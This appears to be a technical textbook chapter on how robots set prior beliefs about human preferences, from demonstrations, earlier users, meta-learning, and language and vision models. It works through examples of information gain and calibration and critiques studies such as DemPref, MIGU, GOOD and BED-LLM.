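The usual uniform prior over reward weights, which Tung and colleagues chose, covers every weight vector whose length, √(w₁² + w₂² + …), is at most 1. These vectors fill a disc when there are two features and a solid ball when there are three. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call this prior a natural choice for a robot that has no information yet about the person.

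The prior needs a bound because a constant probability density over an infinite space can't add up to 1. The bound also fixes a scale that can't be inferred from the person's answers, since doubling every weight affects the answers exactly as doubling β does. A person with strong preferences who answers carelessly looks the same as one with mild preferences who answers carefully. When the length of the weights is limited to 1, β describes how consistently a person with the strongest allowed preferences will choose. With β = 1, if two movements differ by 2 in the direction of the weights, a person with weights of length 1 picks the better movement 88% of the time, and one with weights of length 0.5 picks it 73% of the time.

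This prior's assumptions about the person depend on the number of features, so it is less neutral than it looks. In a unit ball with k dimensions, the fraction of the volume within distance r of the centre is r^k. With two features, weight vectors shorter than 0.5 get a quarter of the probability. With eight, they get only 0.4%, so the robot starts out almost certain that the person has strong preferences about something. Each individual weight also tends to be closer to zero as features are added, because its standard deviation is 1/√(k + 2), or 0.50 with two features and 0.32 with eight. A designer who adds six irrelevant features to be safe therefore also makes the prior favour smaller weights on the two relevant ones.

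The effect of a uniform prior also depends on the units. If the designer measures one distance in centimetres instead of metres, the same ball of weights allows that distance a hundred times as much influence on the reward. Designers have to put the features on comparable scales before a uniform prior is meaningful, and choosing those scales requires a judgement about what people are likely to care about.

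### Asking for the prior outright

A person may be able to give the robot its first probabilities. In *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication*, Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2025) tested three interfaces for doing this with the locations of objects, which are easier to study than wishes because there is a right answer. In an online experiment, 28 people had to tell a robot where an umbrella and a bag might be in an office. Each person used all three interfaces in turn: sliders for exact probabilities, a brush for painting a heat map, and a ranked list of places.

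Ranking took 109 seconds on average and the sliders took 152. People also found ranking easier to use and less mentally demanding. Porfirio and colleagues found that ranking was not significantly less accurate than the sliders at capturing the order of the places, but painting a heat map was significantly less accurate than both. They then simulated a robot that searched the office using each person's input. It needed an average of 40 steps with the rankings, 32 with the sliders and 31 with the heat maps, but no two interfaces differed significantly. The researchers had told the participants how likely each place was, so the experiment measured how well people can express a belief they already hold, not whether their beliefs are accurate.

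A robot needs probabilities to calculate information gain, and a ranking doesn't include any. The robot can get them by averaging over every set of probabilities that fits the order. If a person ranks the cups blue, red, glass, the averages are 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111, close to the 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 that the robot in the opening example derived from watching breakfasts. The entropy is 1.30 bits, compared with 1.58 for equal probabilities. Averaging is again a symmetry argument and has the same weakness, but here it only fills in what the person left out.

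This isn't worth doing for a single cup of tea, because a person with time to rank the cups could just say which one they want. It makes more sense when the robot will reuse the prior over many requests.

### Starting from demonstrations

People can also show the robot what they want. In DemPref, a method from Palan and colleagues, the person first demonstrates the task, for example by steering the robot arm. The robot uses the demonstrations to turn the uniform prior over the ball into a more concentrated one, then asks preference queries starting from that prior.

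The first stage treats a demonstration as a noisily rational choice among all possible movements:

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · Φ)

Here Φ is the total of each feature over all the demonstrations, and w · Φ is the reward the weights w give them. For example, suppose the delivery robot from the previous section has three equally likely samples for the weights on saving time and avoiding grass: (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). The customer steers it along a route that takes one unit longer than average and crosses three units less grass. The three samples give this route rewards of −0.2, 1.0 and 2.2. With β = 1, their probabilities change from a third each to 0.065, 0.216 and 0.718.

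The demonstration also changes how much the robot can expect to learn from each question. One question in the earlier example was about a route that saved two units of time but crossed two more units of grass. Before the demonstration, the answer would have given the robot an expected 0.15 bits of information. Afterwards it would give about 0.08, because the robot can already guess that this customer will avoid the grass.

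The formula's weakness is that it leaves out the denominator of the noisily rational model, a sum over every route the customer could have taken. The denominator would cancel the effect of adding the same amount to a feature of every route. Without it, a robot that measures its hand's height from the floor will draw a different conclusion from one that measures from the table, even though both saw the same demonstration.

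In simulations by Palan and colleagues, one demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 queries. They used three tasks: driving on a motorway, landing a spacecraft, and reaching past an obstacle with a robot arm. With one demonstration and ten queries, the robot's weights came as close to the true ones as they did without the demonstration after 30 queries in the driving task, 35 in the landing task and 20 in the reaching task. These experiments chose queries by volume removal, an older criterion than information gain, so the reduction might differ for a robot that uses information gain.

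More demonstrations didn't always help. Three were better than one for the landing task, but for driving they were better only during the first ten queries. For the robot arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, so a larger number of poor ones concentrated the prior further from the truth. The formula treats demonstrations as independent evidence, so a flaw repeated in three routes counts three times. If the customer in the example had equal weights but steered far from the grass each time because the joystick was awkward, one demonstration would give the true weights a probability of 0.216, and three would give them 0.027.

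Palan and colleagues recommend a single demonstration. Bıyık and colleagues, who developed the method further, also set β much lower for demonstrations than for answers (0.02 instead of 1 in most of their experiments), which keeps a clumsy demonstration from dominating the prior. Another reason for caution is that people don't always want the robot to behave as they do. Both papers cite research in which people preferred an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves.

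One remedy is to reuse the demonstration in later queries. In a variant of DemPref, each query shows the demonstration and two new movements, and the person ranks all three. The winner takes the demonstration's place in the next query. Every query therefore contains at least one reasonable option, and the person can correct a poor demonstration by ranking another movement above it. In the landing task, ten of these queries achieved as much as about 20 queries without a carried-over movement when the demonstration was low-quality, and about 15 when it was high-quality.

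DemPref also did well with real people. Fifteen participants used a keyboard to steer a Fetch robot's arm towards a goal, keeping it low and away from a box. Each trained the robot in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 queries. Palan and colleagues had picked these numbers because they worked about equally well for a simulated person. Participants significantly preferred the robot trained with queries, and would rather use that system again. The robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't reach for the goal, because it had learned to give too much weight to avoiding the box. But participants did not find answering queries significantly easier than giving demonstrations, and some complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each query.

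### Why the demonstrations should come first

Bıyık and colleagues argue that a robot should collect demonstrations before it asks questions. A demonstration contains the same information whenever it arrives, but seeing it first can help the robot choose better questions. The same reasoning applies to any evidence that the robot receives passively.

In the robot waiter example, all five dishes are equally likely, and at some point the robot will overhear whether the customer wants a red-sauce dish. If it asks a question first, no question gains more than "Is it a red-sauce dish?", which gains 0.971 bits, but the overheard remark then adds nothing. If it listens first, it gets the same 0.971 bits without asking and can use its question to divide the remaining dishes. This raises the expected total to 1.92 bits, almost twice as much.

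Bıyık and colleagues give a proof that demonstrations followed by questions provide at least as much information as the reverse order. The key step is sound for one question, but for a series of questions it requires the robot to find the best possible series. Their robot instead picks the best next question each time, because finding the best series is computationally intractable. The proof also assumes that people would give the same demonstration in either order, but someone who has just answered 15 questions about obstacles might steer around them more carefully when giving a demonstration.

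In simulations of four tasks, with one demonstration and up to 15 queries, the learned weights were consistently but only slightly closer to the truth when the demonstration came before the queries. Leaving out the demonstration made the weights much less accurate, especially during the first few queries. The demonstration was the best movement from a very large set, so these results don't show what happens with a clumsy one.

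### Keeping only what the demonstrations taught well

A demonstration can be useful for learning about some features of a task and useless for others. Someone teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee may steer it carefully around a laptop but ignore how close it comes to a person. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* therefore treats each feature separately. It keeps what the robot learned well from the demonstrations, discards what it seemed to learn about features the person neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero.

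The robot first samples weights from the belief it formed from the demonstrations and fits a Gaussian to them, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. It then sorts the features into the three groups. It identifies the neglected features with an earlier method based on variance in the demonstrations. To identify the irrelevant ones, it gives a language model a description of the task and collects ten votes on whether each feature matters.

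Next, the robot edits the Gaussian one group at a time. The edits are easiest to describe in terms of precision, the inverse of the covariance, which is high when the robot is certain and zero when it has no information.

| Group of features | New mean | New precision |
|---|---|---|
| Taught well | Same as before | Inverse of this group's part of Σ |
| Neglected | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | c × τ for each feature |

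In the last row, c is the fraction of votes for "irrelevant", and τ is the median precision of the well-taught features taken one at a time. The robot therefore holds a feature's weight near zero about as firmly as it holds its well-taught weights if all ten votes are for "irrelevant", and less firmly if only six are. The new prior has no correlations between the groups.

Suppose the demonstrations left the robot with weights of 0.60 on distance from the laptop, 0.05 on distance from the person and 0.30 on distance from an apple, with standard deviations of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15. The apple's weight is an accident of the routes the teacher took. The edited prior keeps 0.60 ± 0.10 for the laptop, which is a precision of 1/0.10², or 100. If nine of the ten votes call the apple irrelevant, its weight becomes 0 with nine-tenths of that precision, 90, or a standard deviation of about 0.105. The person's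 weight no longer has a preferred value, but the unit ball still limits it. If the laptop's weight is 0.60 and the apple's is 0, the person's must lie between −0.8 and 0.8.

The flat prior considerably reduces the number of questions the robot needs to ask. If the true weight on distance from the person is 0.60, it lies 5.5 standard deviations from the mean of the original prior. Even if every answer favoured the true value over the mean by nine to one, the robot would need seven answers to consider the two equally likely. With the flat prior, it would favour the true value after one answer. The flat prior also makes this weight the one the robot is most uncertain about, so choosing questions by information gain leads it to ask about movements that differ in their distance from the person, without a special rule.

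The robot can also use the diagnosis before each query to tell the human that it is unsure about the distance to the person and ask them to concentrate on that feature. It then treats the answer as evidence about that feature only.

### How much the edited prior helped

The simulations had two scenes, in which a robot arm carried a utensil near a stove or a mug of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had eight features, four of which mattered. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, and the experiment covered every such combination, 20 in all. It measured the true reward of the movements that the robot ranked highest.

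Across the 20 combinations, the edited prior did better than the standard method, which starts from the unedited belief, by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

The improvement comes from editing the belief, since replacing the original belief with an unedited Gaussian made the results worse than the standard method's. Holding irrelevant features near zero helped, but less than the full method did, which suggests that it is important to discard the misleading evidence about neglected features. The full method also did better than a robot that kept the unedited belief and deliberately asked about the neglected features, so asking about the right features is apparently not enough if the robot starts out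 confident in the wrong answer.

All of this depends on sorting the features correctly. In some of the simulations, the diagnosis wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, for example the height above the table in the coffee scene. The robot then threw away good evidence and reset the weight to zero. It started with a lower reward than a robot with the correct diagnosis, and the gap lasted until the answers had replaced the lost information. The paper's learning curves show this gap, but the paper gives no figure for the average loss. Classing a neglected feature as irrelevant looks more dangerous, because the robot would hold its weight near zero and have little reason to ask about it. In the coffee example, the true weight of 0.60 would be nearly six standard deviations from zero.

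In a study with the coffee scene, twelve people answered ten queries in each of two tasks under four conditions: the standard or edited prior, with or without an explanation of what the robot was unsure about. The edited prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, by about the same amount. Using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate gains, which makes sense because the robot asks about the neglected feature while the person is paying attention to it.

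The study tested the method under favourable circumstances. The robot had the correct sorting of the features in every condition, so the results don't show how it performs when the diagnosis is wrong. The demonstrations came from a simulation. The experimenters also told the participants what to aim for, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop, so the participants had no private wishes for the robot to discover.

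Their ratings were more mixed than the reward scores. The explanation made the queries easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and it reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100. The edited prior had no effect on workload. Participants didn't significantly prefer any of the four conditions, and some disliked concentrating on one feature when they wanted to balance several. The simulations partly support this complaint. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, the results with explanations peaked after a few queries and then declined. Answers about one feature increased its weight, and because the weights have to stay inside the ball, the well-taught weights shrank. The paper suggests broadening the person's attention again as the robot becomes more certain, but doesn't test this.

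Finally, a real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen, using rewards learned in simulation. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to a cat, the arm kept the knife clear of the cat after ten queries with the edited prior, but brought it noticeably closer with the standard method. When the demonstrations had neglected the blade's direction, both methods worked about equally well, because the available movements varied so much in direction that almost any query was informative about it.

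### Types learned from earlier users

A new user hasn't demonstrated anything to the robot yet, but other people may have. In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues apply their idea of types of person to another task, in which a robot holds a box while someone finishes its surface. People differ in how they want the box positioned.

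Fifteen people first demonstrated the task by telling the robot how to move. Each demonstration is a sequence of alternating human and robot actions. The algorithm represents a type as a table of how often each action follows each other action, and it finds the types as follows:

1. Fill in a table at random for each type.
2. Assign each sequence to the table that makes it most probable.
3. Recalculate each table by counting the transitions in the sequences assigned to it.
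4. Repeat the last two steps until no sequence changes type.

The algorithm repeats this with different numbers of types and stops when adding another no longer makes the groups much tighter. Here it found four, which differed in whether the box went to the left or right and whether the robot tilted and lowered it. For each type, the robot then learned a reward from the demonstrations. A new person's first movements help the robot infer their type.

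The sizes of the groups can provide the prior. If seven of the 15 people belonged to one type, four to another, three to the next and one to the last, the probabilities would be 0.47, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.07. Knowing how common the types are lowers the entropy by only a quarter of a bit, from 2 bits for four equally likely types to 1.75. Most of the benefit comes from knowing which types exist, because that reduces a very large number of possible preferences to four. With so few people, the 0.07 is only a rough estimate. A common correction adds one imaginary person to each type, which raises it to 2/19, or 0.11, and would also give a type with no members a probability above zero.

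Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the robot with 36 new people and analysed the results for 30. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the learned types than when they directed it themselves. They also found it more responsive with the learned types than with types and rewards that an expert had defined by hand. The task took an average of 103 seconds with the learned types, 107 with manual control and 111 with the expert's version, but these differences were not significant. The robot's anticipation saved time in positions where people struggled to work out how to move the box, but people were faster giving the commands themselves where only a few simple movements were needed.

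The experiment doesn't measure how many questions such a prior saves, since the robot didn't ask any. The types may also reflect where someone was standing more than any lasting preference, because the researchers told people to work from four different places around the box, and each place called for a different position of the box. Such types are still useful to a robot in a factory, but they wouldn't justify remembering a person's type from one day to the next.

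### Models trained on earlier tasks

Grouping users into types works when a few patterns cover most people. When the reward is a neural network, a robot can instead use what it learned from other tasks. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) trains a network on comparisons from earlier tasks so that it can learn a new task from relatively few answers. For instance, comparisons about opening windows and drawers could help it learn the reward for opening a door.

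Simply training one network on all the earlier tasks would produce a compromise between them. Hejna and Sadigh use a method called MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for a good place to start learning:

ψ ← ψ − b × ∇ Σᵢ L(ψ − a × ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

Here ψ stands for the network's parameters, Dᵢ for the comparisons from earlier task i, L for the error in predicting them, and a and b for step sizes. The inner part takes one practice step to fit task i. The outer part changes the starting parameters so that the network predicts well *after* that step. For a new task, the robot starts from these parameters and adjusts them in a few steps using the person's answers.

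The result is only loosely a prior, because the network doesn't assign probabilities to different rewards. But the starting parameters act like one, since a few steps can't move the network very far from them. To estimate uncertainty, Hejna and Sadigh train several networks and ask about the pairs of movements on which the networks' predictions disagree most. Whenever new answers arrive, they return to the starting parameters and retrain on all the answers. Continuing from the latest parameters gave worse results.

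After learning from ten earlier tasks, the method reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of six new simulated tasks, using a twentieth of the queries that an earlier system, PEBBLE, had used. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few. For opening a drawer, which took PEBBLE 25,000 queries, a twentieth is still 1,250. The simulated person also answered every query correctly according to the true reward. Hejna and Sadigh report that needing fewer queries made it practical to train robots with answers from real people.

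This result doesn't count the comparisons needed for the earlier tasks. Those took little effort to collect in these experiments, because the rewards of the earlier tasks were known and a program could generate the answers. A company with thousands of robots could use the same prior for many customers, but a laboratory with one robot and one new task might put more work into building the prior than it saves by asking fewer questions. The saving also depends on how similar the tasks are. A robot can learn something about doors from tasks with windows and drawers, but probably not how close to a baby it may run a vacuum cleaner.

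A robot that uses a person's own history doesn't have to assume that they resemble other people. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes a system that talks to a user and stores what it learns as short written rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." It applies the rules to later requests and changes them only if the new version does at least as well on the decisions it has already made. The system makes up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than a method that learns continually from corrections. This reduces computation but doesn't show that the system asks users fewer questions.

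Written rules are easy for the user to check, but they don't come with probabilities. If the robot took the rule about cold drinks literally, it would give hot coffee a probability of zero, even on a freezing morning. A builder could instead set the probability from the rule's record. If the rule has been right in 19 of the last 20 decisions, cold drinks could start at 0.95, which still leaves the robot some reason to ask.

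## Taking the first probabilities from language and vision models

A robot in a new home has no record of what its owner likes, and there may be no earlier users to compare the owner with. But a model trained on a huge collection of text and pictures already contains a lot of information about what people usually want. Given a photograph of a kitchen and the request "bring me a mug for my coffee", the model can list the mugs in view and score how likely each is to be the one the owner wants. The robot can use the list as its hypothesis space and the scores as its prior, without collecting any data of its own.

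Any positive numbers that add up to 1 will work in Bayes' rule, but they should be called probabilities only if they are *calibrated*. Of the candidates to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 0.7, about 70% turn out to be what the person wanted. In the opening example, people want the blue cup 70% of the time, the red one 20% and the glass one 10%. If a model instead gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the order is correct, but the entropy is 0.54 bits instead of 1.16, and the expected information gain of "the blue one?" is 0.21 bits instead of 0.46. The robot is therefore more likely to fetch the blue cup without asking, and that choice will be wrong 30% of the time rather than the 10% implied by the model's numbers.

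### Multiplying a model's scores by a gesture

MIGU, the system from Lu and colleagues that combines words with pointing, calculates its belief in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, takes the instruction and the camera image. It draws a box around each candidate object or region and gives it a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. A segmentation model picks out the pixels that belong to each candidate, and a depth camera turns them into points in three-dimensional space.
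3. A geometric model calculates how probable the observed pointing direction would be if the person meant each of those points.
4. The robot multiplies this likelihood by the candidate's confidence, keeps the highest product for each candidate, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1.

The geometric model starts at the person's eye because people misjudge where things are before they point at them. Lu and colleagues take the size of these errors from research on human vision, using a standard deviation of 0.044 radians (about 2.5 degrees) in direction and 4% in distance. For an object two metres away, this is about 9 centimetres sideways and 8 in depth. Seen from a fingertip half a metre in front of the eye, the sideways error is about 3.4 degrees. The model then adds the error in estimating the hand's direction from the camera image.

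Suppose these errors together have a standard deviation of 4 degrees. A person asks for a mug for their coffee and points roughly towards two mugs and a glass.

| Candidate | Confidence | Angle from pointing direction | Relative likelihood of gesture | Product | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue mug | 0.9 | 5° | 0.458 | 0.412 | 0.577 |
| Red mug | 0.8 | 8° | 0.135 | 0.108 | 0.152 |
| Glass | 0.2 | 1° | 0.969 | 0.194 | 0.271 |

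The gesture alone would give the glass a probability of 0.62, while the confidences would barely separate the two mugs, at 0.47 and 0.42. Combining the gesture with the confidences gives the blue mug the highest probability, and a human helper would probably bring that mug too.

The belief depends only on the ratios between the confidences, so doubling them all would leave it unchanged. But if the model had given the glass 0.02 instead of 0.2, the belief in the glass would have dropped from 0.27 to 0.04. Both scores mean "unlikely", and without calibration the robot can't tell which is closer to the truth. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the confidences are "a relative prior rather than a calibrated probability", and say that reliable calibration would require a huge dataset from the same domain.

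The multiplication also assumes that, once the target is known, the gesture and the model's score are independent evidence. If the vision-language model gave higher scores to objects near the pointing arm in the picture, the gesture would count twice.

### What each source of evidence contributed

Lu and colleagues tested MIGU on 100 real scenes in which they knew the target. They removed or replaced parts of the system and measured its accuracy and its Brier score, which penalizes misplaced confidence. The Brier score is the sum, over all candidates, of the squared difference between the candidate's probability and the truth, which is 1 for the target and 0 for anything else. It is 0 for certainty about the target and 2 for certainty about a wrong candidate. The last column gives the Brier score of an imaginary robot that has the same accuracy but is always certain of its first choice.

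| Version | Accuracy | Brier score | If always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Without the semantic prior | 51% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Without the geometry | 46% | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Model chooses among marked objects | 77% | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Separate object detector finds the boxes | 60% | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Model refines its proposals in rounds | 42% | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Model chooses from a grid over the image | 40% | 1.02 | 1.20 |

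Neither source did well alone. How much combining them helped depends partly on the scenes, which included ambiguous wording, ambiguous gestures and both at once. In a kitchen with a single mug, the words would have been enough to identify it. The full system ranked the right target first or second in 95% of the scenes, so a question that distinguished between the top two candidates could have corrected many of its mistakes.

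The versions in the bottom four rows differ from the full system only in how they get the semantic prior, yet their accuracy ranges from 40% to 77%. The grid version was also nearly as overconfident as a robot that is always certain. A builder who tried only that version might conclude that vision-language models are useless for this task.

The ablation doesn't separate the effect of the model's list of candidates from the effect of its scores for them. Testing whether the scores are useful would require comparing the full system with a version that has the same list but gives every candidate the same confidence.

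### Proposing, removing and ranking goals

All of MIGU's candidates are in front of the camera, but when a person tells a robot what they like for breakfast, the possible goals have to come from the conversation. Ma and colleagues call their version of this problem an *open-universe assistance game*, an idea they borrowed from POMDPs in which the robot doesn't know how many objects exist. The set of possible goals can change at every step, so the model must also include probabilities for how it will change.

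Their method, GOOD (short for "goals from open-ended dialogue"), approximates the belief with three operations. After a round of conversation, a language model *proposes* a few new lists of up to eight goals each. These can include things the person hasn't mentioned but probably wants. The model also *removes* lists that have become irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive. One placeholder, which stands for any goal not yet on the lists, always stays. The model then *ranks* the remaining lists.

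The simple way to rank the lists is to ask the language model for the most likely one. A more elaborate way is a tournament, in which the model compares two lists at a time and either picks the one that better represents what the person wants or rates them equally likely or equally unlikely. A win adds two points to a list's win score, and a loss adds two to its loss score. A tie adds fewer than two points to both lists' win scores if the model rates them likely, or to both loss scores if it rates them unlikely.

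Ma and colleagues summarize the results with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. Its two parameters are α, the win score plus 1, and β, the loss score plus 1:

mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / ((α + β)² × (α + β + 1))

The robot acts on a list if the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. Two wins without a loss give a mean of 5/6, or 0.833, which is too low. A list passes with three, which give a mean of 7/8, or 0.875, and a variance of 0.012. A list with one loss needs eight wins to pass. To save computation, the robot compares only 30% of the possible pairs. With ten lists, this is 13 or 14 comparisons, or fewer than three per list on average, so even an unbeaten list may not pass in one round.

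The mean is an estimated win rate, not the probability that the person wants what is on the list. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 51% to one list and 49% to another. If it consistently picks the likelier list, that list's win rate will approach 1. Two compatible lists can also both have win rates of 0.9, so the rates needn't add up to 1. The variance is also too low, because each clear result counts as two observations and repeated judgements by one model about one conversation aren't independent. The thresholds may still be useful for deciding when to act, but a builder who wants to calculate entropy would first have to convert the win rates into probabilities.

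### How well GOOD worked

The 2026 revision of the paper tests the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions, each with 20 candidate goals made by rephrasing the five answer choices four times. The tournament ranked a correct goal first every time, while asking models directly for the likeliest goal, or for a probability for each, worked 56–63% of the time. The tournament lost this advantage when a model had to generate the candidates itself and could miss the right one. Its accuracy then fell to 33%, about the same as the other methods.

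Ma and colleagues then tested the whole system on grocery shopping, programming and household robotics. The robot was simulated in AI2-THOR, a virtual home, where it could open, pick up, slice or cook things and teleport between positions. A language model played the user from a written profile, such as that of a person who wants their valuables in a safe before a holiday. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat agents that worked from the conversation or a summary of it, though it cost slightly more per round. The differences were larger for the robot and for programming than for groceries, where many baskets suited the same person.

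Another language model judged most of these results. In a smaller study, people also rated the robot's actions for four of the profiles.

| Method | Rating by people | Rating by language model |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, no explicit goals | 43.8% | 29.1% |
| GOOD with direct ranking | 61.9% | 48.1% |
| GOOD with the tournament | 63.5% | 75.9% |

People agreed that keeping track of goals helped, but they rated the two ways of ranking goals almost the same, whereas the language model rated the two methods 28 points apart. For groceries, people rated direct ranking slightly higher than the tournament. These results are decent evidence that writing the goals down helps, but they only weakly support the tournament's numbers. GOOD also usually talked to the user for more rounds than the other agents, so some of its advantage may come from asking more questions.

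### Keeping the list and discarding the weights

A system can use a model's suggestions without trusting its opinion of how likely they are. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, do this for the game of 20 Questions, in which a player has to identify an animal, celebrity or thing. There is no robot, but the problem resembles that of a robot with an open-ended list of goals. The method repeats these steps:

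1. A language model writes a varied list of candidates in one go. The aim is to have at least 15.
2. The model checks each candidate against the earlier answers. The method drops a candidate if the model gives any of those answers a probability below 0.2 for it, and keeps the candidates from the previous turn that still fit.
3. Every remaining candidate gets the same probability.
4. The model writes up to 15 possible questions and predicts how each candidate would lead the other player to answer. The method asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

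The first three steps correct two faults in the model's beliefs. When Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 separate guesses from a model after two answers, most of the guesses named one of a few famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. The model also made guesses that contradicted earlier answers. After being told that a person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini listed 15 names, including Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

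The method still uses the model's probabilities for the answers because these are easier to get right. "Is this person European?" has only a few possible answers, and a model that has learned about the candidate can usually predict the right one. The probability of the candidate itself is harder to get right because the model has to divide probability among everything it could have written. The problem is worse when the candidate is a paragraph about someone's tastes, because the same tastes could be described in many ways.

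The table gives GPT-4o's success rates after 20 questions, with 100 targets in each category. The middle column is for a version that calculates information gain from the model's raw beliefs, without the filtering.

| Category | Model asks unaided | BED-LLM with raw beliefs | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45% | 25% | 93% |
| Celebrities | 45% | 52% | 86% |
| Things | 34% | 19% | 64% |

When the belief is bad, choosing questions by information gain can be worse than using the questions the model generates unaided. The full method raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points over the unaided model, averaged across six language models and all three categories. The raw-belief version dropped both the filtering and the equal weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

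In a second test, on film preferences, the method asked each of 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films. Choudhury and colleagues based the users on real people's film ratings. The method's recommendations were better than the unaided model's, but the improvement was smaller than in the guessing game.

BED-LLM weights all candidates equally, so the model no longer sets the weights directly. But as with the pasta and salad, a kind of candidate gets a higher total probability when the model lists more of them. If it lists twelve actors and three scientists, the robot starts with a probability of 0.8 that the person is an actor.

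### How well models ask unaided

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) measured the quality of questions more directly, using the game Battleship. This study has no robot either. A player must find four ships hidden on a 64-square board, using up to 15 yes-or-no questions and 40 shots. A partner who can see the ships answers the questions.

Because the game has exact rules, a program can sample boards that fit what the player has seen and give more weight to those that agree with the answers. The belief therefore doesn't depend on a language model's output, and the researchers can use it to evaluate each question. They assume that answers are wrong 10% of the time, as in the cup example, so a yes-or-no question can provide at most 0.531 bits of information.

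| Player | Bits per question, unaided | Questions that could reveal nothing | Bits per question, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 18.5% | 0.469 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.6% | 0.476 |
| People | 0.351 | 2.8% | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 0.499 |

In the last column, the model wrote up to ten questions and the program chose the one with the highest expected information gain. This almost doubled the information that Llama-4-Scout got from each question, so the model could already write good questions but didn't reliably pick them. The same was true of GPT-4o in 20 Questions. It identified 70% of the animals when it chose from the questions generated by BED-LLM, and 93% when BED-LLM chose by expected information gain. GPT-5 asked better questions than people did and gained little from the selection. All these models are more than a year old, so help with choosing questions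 may matter less for current ones.

Better questions did little to improve the weaker models' play. Grand and colleagues score a player's shots from 0 to 1, with higher scores for hitting more ships and wasting fewer shots. Using the program's belief to select questions raised Llama-4-Scout's score only from 0.367 to 0.393. Using it to choose shots as well raised the score to 0.741, slightly above GPT-5's unaided 0.716. The model had been getting useful answers but failing to act on them. A household robot could have the same problem if it calculates a belief to choose its questions, then hands the conversation to a language model that plans without using that belief.

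The Battleship method would be hard to transfer to a home, because no set of rules generates everything a person might want. The robot would need a language model to list the possibilities, as in BED-LLM. The information gain the robot calculates would then be only as reliable as that list.

### Whether to trust the weights

The best-supported reason to use these models is their common sense, which raised MIGU's accuracy from 51% to 83%. In one trial, the robot was holding a cup and the person pointed to where it should go. The gesture alone gave a lot of probability to the floor and to places near a bin, while the model's scores favoured a table. There is also good evidence that models can handle open-ended goals, since BED-LLM identified most of the animals and celebrities without seeing the list of targets.

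Doing without training data also has an advantage. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, a system trained on labelled examples of people pointing did worst, probably because the new scenes differed from those examples. But builders still need some data to check the calibration.

Overconfidence can affect the answer model as well as the prior. In *CA-BED*, Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026) ask language models to state probabilities as text, because many models either don't reveal the probabilities of their words or produce extreme ones. They also tested an older method that rules out every candidate that doesn't match an answer. It succeeded in 60.4% of games in a version of 20 Questions with 111 possible targets. When they softened the predicted answers so that a mismatch only lowered a candidate's probability, success rose to 89.2%, but nearly every game used all 20 questions because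 the method still required certainty before stopping. Stopping at a probability of 0.8 cut the average to 12.8 questions, with a success rate of 90.1%. The improvement was much smaller in a set of murder mysteries, from 29% to 33%, where the evidence was more ambiguous.

A seemingly cosmetic change to the prompt can change the prior. MIGU's accuracy roughly halved when the model chose from a grid, and GOOD's ranking test gave very different results depending on whether the model compared goals in pairs or judged them all at once. A builder can guard against this by giving the model several versions of the same request and averaging the probabilities. If they vary widely, the robot has a reason to ask the person. The builder should also repeat the calibration check whenever the prompt or the model changes.

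One way to correct overconfidence is to raise every probability to the same power and divide by the new total. With a power of one half, 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, almost exactly the true frequencies in the cup example. The builder can choose the power that makes a set of recorded choices most probable, much as Ghosal and colleagues measured β. Fitting one number takes far less data than a full calibration. But the correction never changes the order of the candidates, so if the model has ranked a person's favourite last, it stays last.

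### People the model doesn't expect

A model that has learned what most people want might serve unusual people badly. The collapse onto van Gogh and a few other names is a sign of this, especially since the prompt told the model to avoid the most famous people. But that result concerns guesses about celebrities, and none of these studies compares typical users with unusual ones. The profiles in Ma and colleagues include someone who chooses dinner by reading tarot cards and someone who can't stand mushy or strong-smelling food, but the paper reports averages over all the profiles.

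Simulated users may also hide the problem. If a language model plays the user, the wishes it produces are likely to be ones that another language model would guess. Choudhury and colleagues partly address this by using different models to ask and answer the questions, and their method kept its advantage. This suggests that the method can handle differences between models, but real people may differ from all of them.

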